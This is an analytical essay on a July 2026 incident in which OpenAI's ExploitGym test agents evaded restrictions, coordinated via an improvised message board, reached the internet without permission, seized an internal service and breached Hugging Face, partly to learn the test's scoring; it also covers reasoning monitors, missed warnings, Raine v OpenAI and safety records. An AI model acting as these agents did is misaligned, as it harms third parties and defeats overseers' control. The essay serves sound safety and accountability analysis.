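The attack of July 2026 arose from a hazard search. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It was looking for dangerous skills and missed the hazard posed by the agents' behavior during testing. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier signs.

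| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In training, agents with tasks they could not complete tried to get round their restrictions and began leaving notes for one another | None reported |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July incident were still unaware of the board's existence |
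| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI repaired the service, tightened access and resumed testing on 7 July |

The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not find evidence of its involvement until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

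OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already had monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

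That estimate may be too favourable. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the attack, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour, so the version available in July might have done worse. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had let the test continue after the alert in June. But the agents wrote openly about their actions. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", and a monitor that reads such reasoning would have given staff much more information than the June alert did.

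Outsiders have not confirmed the estimate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's member of the team, explains in a summary of the report that it also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigation therefore can't explain why the signs in May and June led to so little.

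METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected some of its judgments during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The concern is understandable, but it is a reason for a regulator that can demand documents to examine the warnings that METR did not examine.

The investigation gives some idea of what a wider search would have cost. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 of computing credits to study about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 50,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 2.4 per cent of them, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 91 per cent chance of including at least one of theirs. At the same rate, studying that sample would have cost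 about $30,000.

The calculation is rough. Only about 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of the first message, so a sample taken that evening could easily have missed them. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents that made mistakes. But even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, at $3m, it would be hard to call it grossly disproportionate to the risk of an attack on another company. Pausing the test on 27 June until somebody had read what the agents were writing would probably have caused only a few days' delay, while the attack led to a much longer pause in training.

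OpenAI may not have been at fault for missing the software flaws its agents used, which were unknown at the time. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, also found parts of the incident surprising. But OpenAI did not need to know about the flaws to see that its agents were ignoring limits, because its own staff had seen them do it in May. Similar behaviour also occurred at other companies. According to The Decoder, METR's review of AI agents inside four companies in early 2026 had documented dozens of incidents in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions. Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their models also broke into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These incidents don't excuse OpenAI, but they suggest that the industry was making a common mistake.

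OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the company's summary says they "should have". The summary's wording concedes more than that an earlier response was possible. It comes close to admitting that OpenAI's response fell below a reasonable standard, which California's attorney general will want to establish.

The incident was partly a failure to search and partly a failure to respond. OpenAI did not run its monitors where it needed them, and when other tools and staff did notice trouble, nobody put the signs together. IANS, a cybersecurity research firm, stresses the response in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), while Forlini stresses the inadequate monitoring in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

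The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

Later improvements don't prove that the earlier search was inadequate, since anyone would improve a system after such an attack. American federal courts don't admit such improvements as proof of negligence, but may admit them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. OpenAI announced the monitoring requirement within six weeks of discovering its role. That is good evidence that it could have monitored these tests in July, though it later spent far more on monitoring than it would have needed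 for this one test.

### Raine v OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, who had been using GPT-4o. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Altman knowingly brought forward the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o and bypassed safety procedures. It alleges that employees took part in "compressed safety testing" against the company's own rules and overrode recommendations to delay the launch. It also accuses unnamed investors of pressing for an early release. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations.

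OpenAI denies responsibility and, in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, blames any harm on "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The family asked for a jury trial, and the newspaper listed the case as still pending in 2026.

If the family proved that OpenAI shortened its testing, they would have shown that it skipped a search it could have done, but they would still have to show that the search would probably have found the danger. More weeks of the same tests might not have helped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations. Single-question tests would miss that weakness however long they continued, but a few days of testing long conversations might reveal it. The family's lawyers would therefore do better to identify a specific test that OpenAI left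 out than to rely on how much it shortened the testing.

OpenAI's argument about unforeseeable use raises the question of what a competent search would have covered. The company's account of the sycophancy episode, published before the Raines sued, contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that it had tested how its models answered questions about suicide, so it had foreseen that users would raise the subject. But it also wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which gives some support to its argument that it could not have foreseen the extent of such use when it launched GPT-4o.

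The amended complaint makes the adequacy of testing less central because it concentrates on OpenAI's alleged decisions to relax its rules about conversations on self-harm. According to TIME (2025), the family's lawyers moved from alleging reckless indifference to alleging intentional misconduct, and will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. If OpenAI knew, there is no need to ask what a better search would have found. The complaint still includes a negligence claim, for which that question could matter, and a strict product liability claim, which generally depends more on whether the product was defective than on how carefully the company tested it.

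Other cases may reach the question first. A lawsuit described by the Tech Justice Law Project also alleges that OpenAI bypassed meaningful safety testing of GPT-4o. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). If any of these cases settled, it would not decide the standard for testing.

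### Records that would show an adequate search

Regulation 3 requires British employers with five or more employees to record the significant findings of their risk assessments. A frontier developer that wanted to defend its search would need to record much more than that, and to do so at the time of the search.

| Record | When to make it | Accusation it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards considered, with reasons for leaving any out | Before testing | The developer never thought of this hazard |
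| For each round: the testers, method, model version, hours, computing budget, and new and repeated finds | During testing | The developer hardly looked |
| The share of planted flaws that testers found | Before relying on a test | The tests could not have found it |
| Which runs the monitors covered, and why the others went without | Before each run | Nobody was watching |
| Every odd remark and alert, with the response and the reason for it | As it happens | Staff ignored the warnings |
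| The estimated cost and benefit of one more round | Before release | Another round was practicable |

A record of which runs the monitors did not cover could have been especially useful to OpenAI. Someone would have had to explain in writing why a test of hacking ability, run with safeguards turned off, needed less monitoring than employees' everyday coding. Trying to explain this might have led OpenAI to monitor the test.

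Developers may fear that such records will help the people who sue them. After the Hugging Face attack, the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. A record that a tester raised a concern and a manager dismissed it would be damaging in court. But a company without records would struggle in a British prosecution under the general duties, because it bears the burden of proof. In American negligence cases, the claimant usually must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, so a developer has more to gain from writing little down, and rules that require records are more important.

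Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They rely partly on nuclear industry research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records could have that effect. They also warn that paperwork can hide a poor search. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear industry had formal compliance procedures that let people overlook uncomfortable knowledge about safety. An inspector should therefore check whether the records ever led the developer to delay a release or add a test.

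METR has proposed that companies log incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the causes of the most serious ones. A developer could also log and investigate every hazard it misses, noting which round of testing should have found it and why it did not. Over several releases, the developer could use the log to estimate how likely its search is to find a hazard, using real hazards as well as planted ones. If a developer found 35 hazards before release and five more appeared in the following six months, its search caught at most 88 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because some hazards will take longer than six months to appear.
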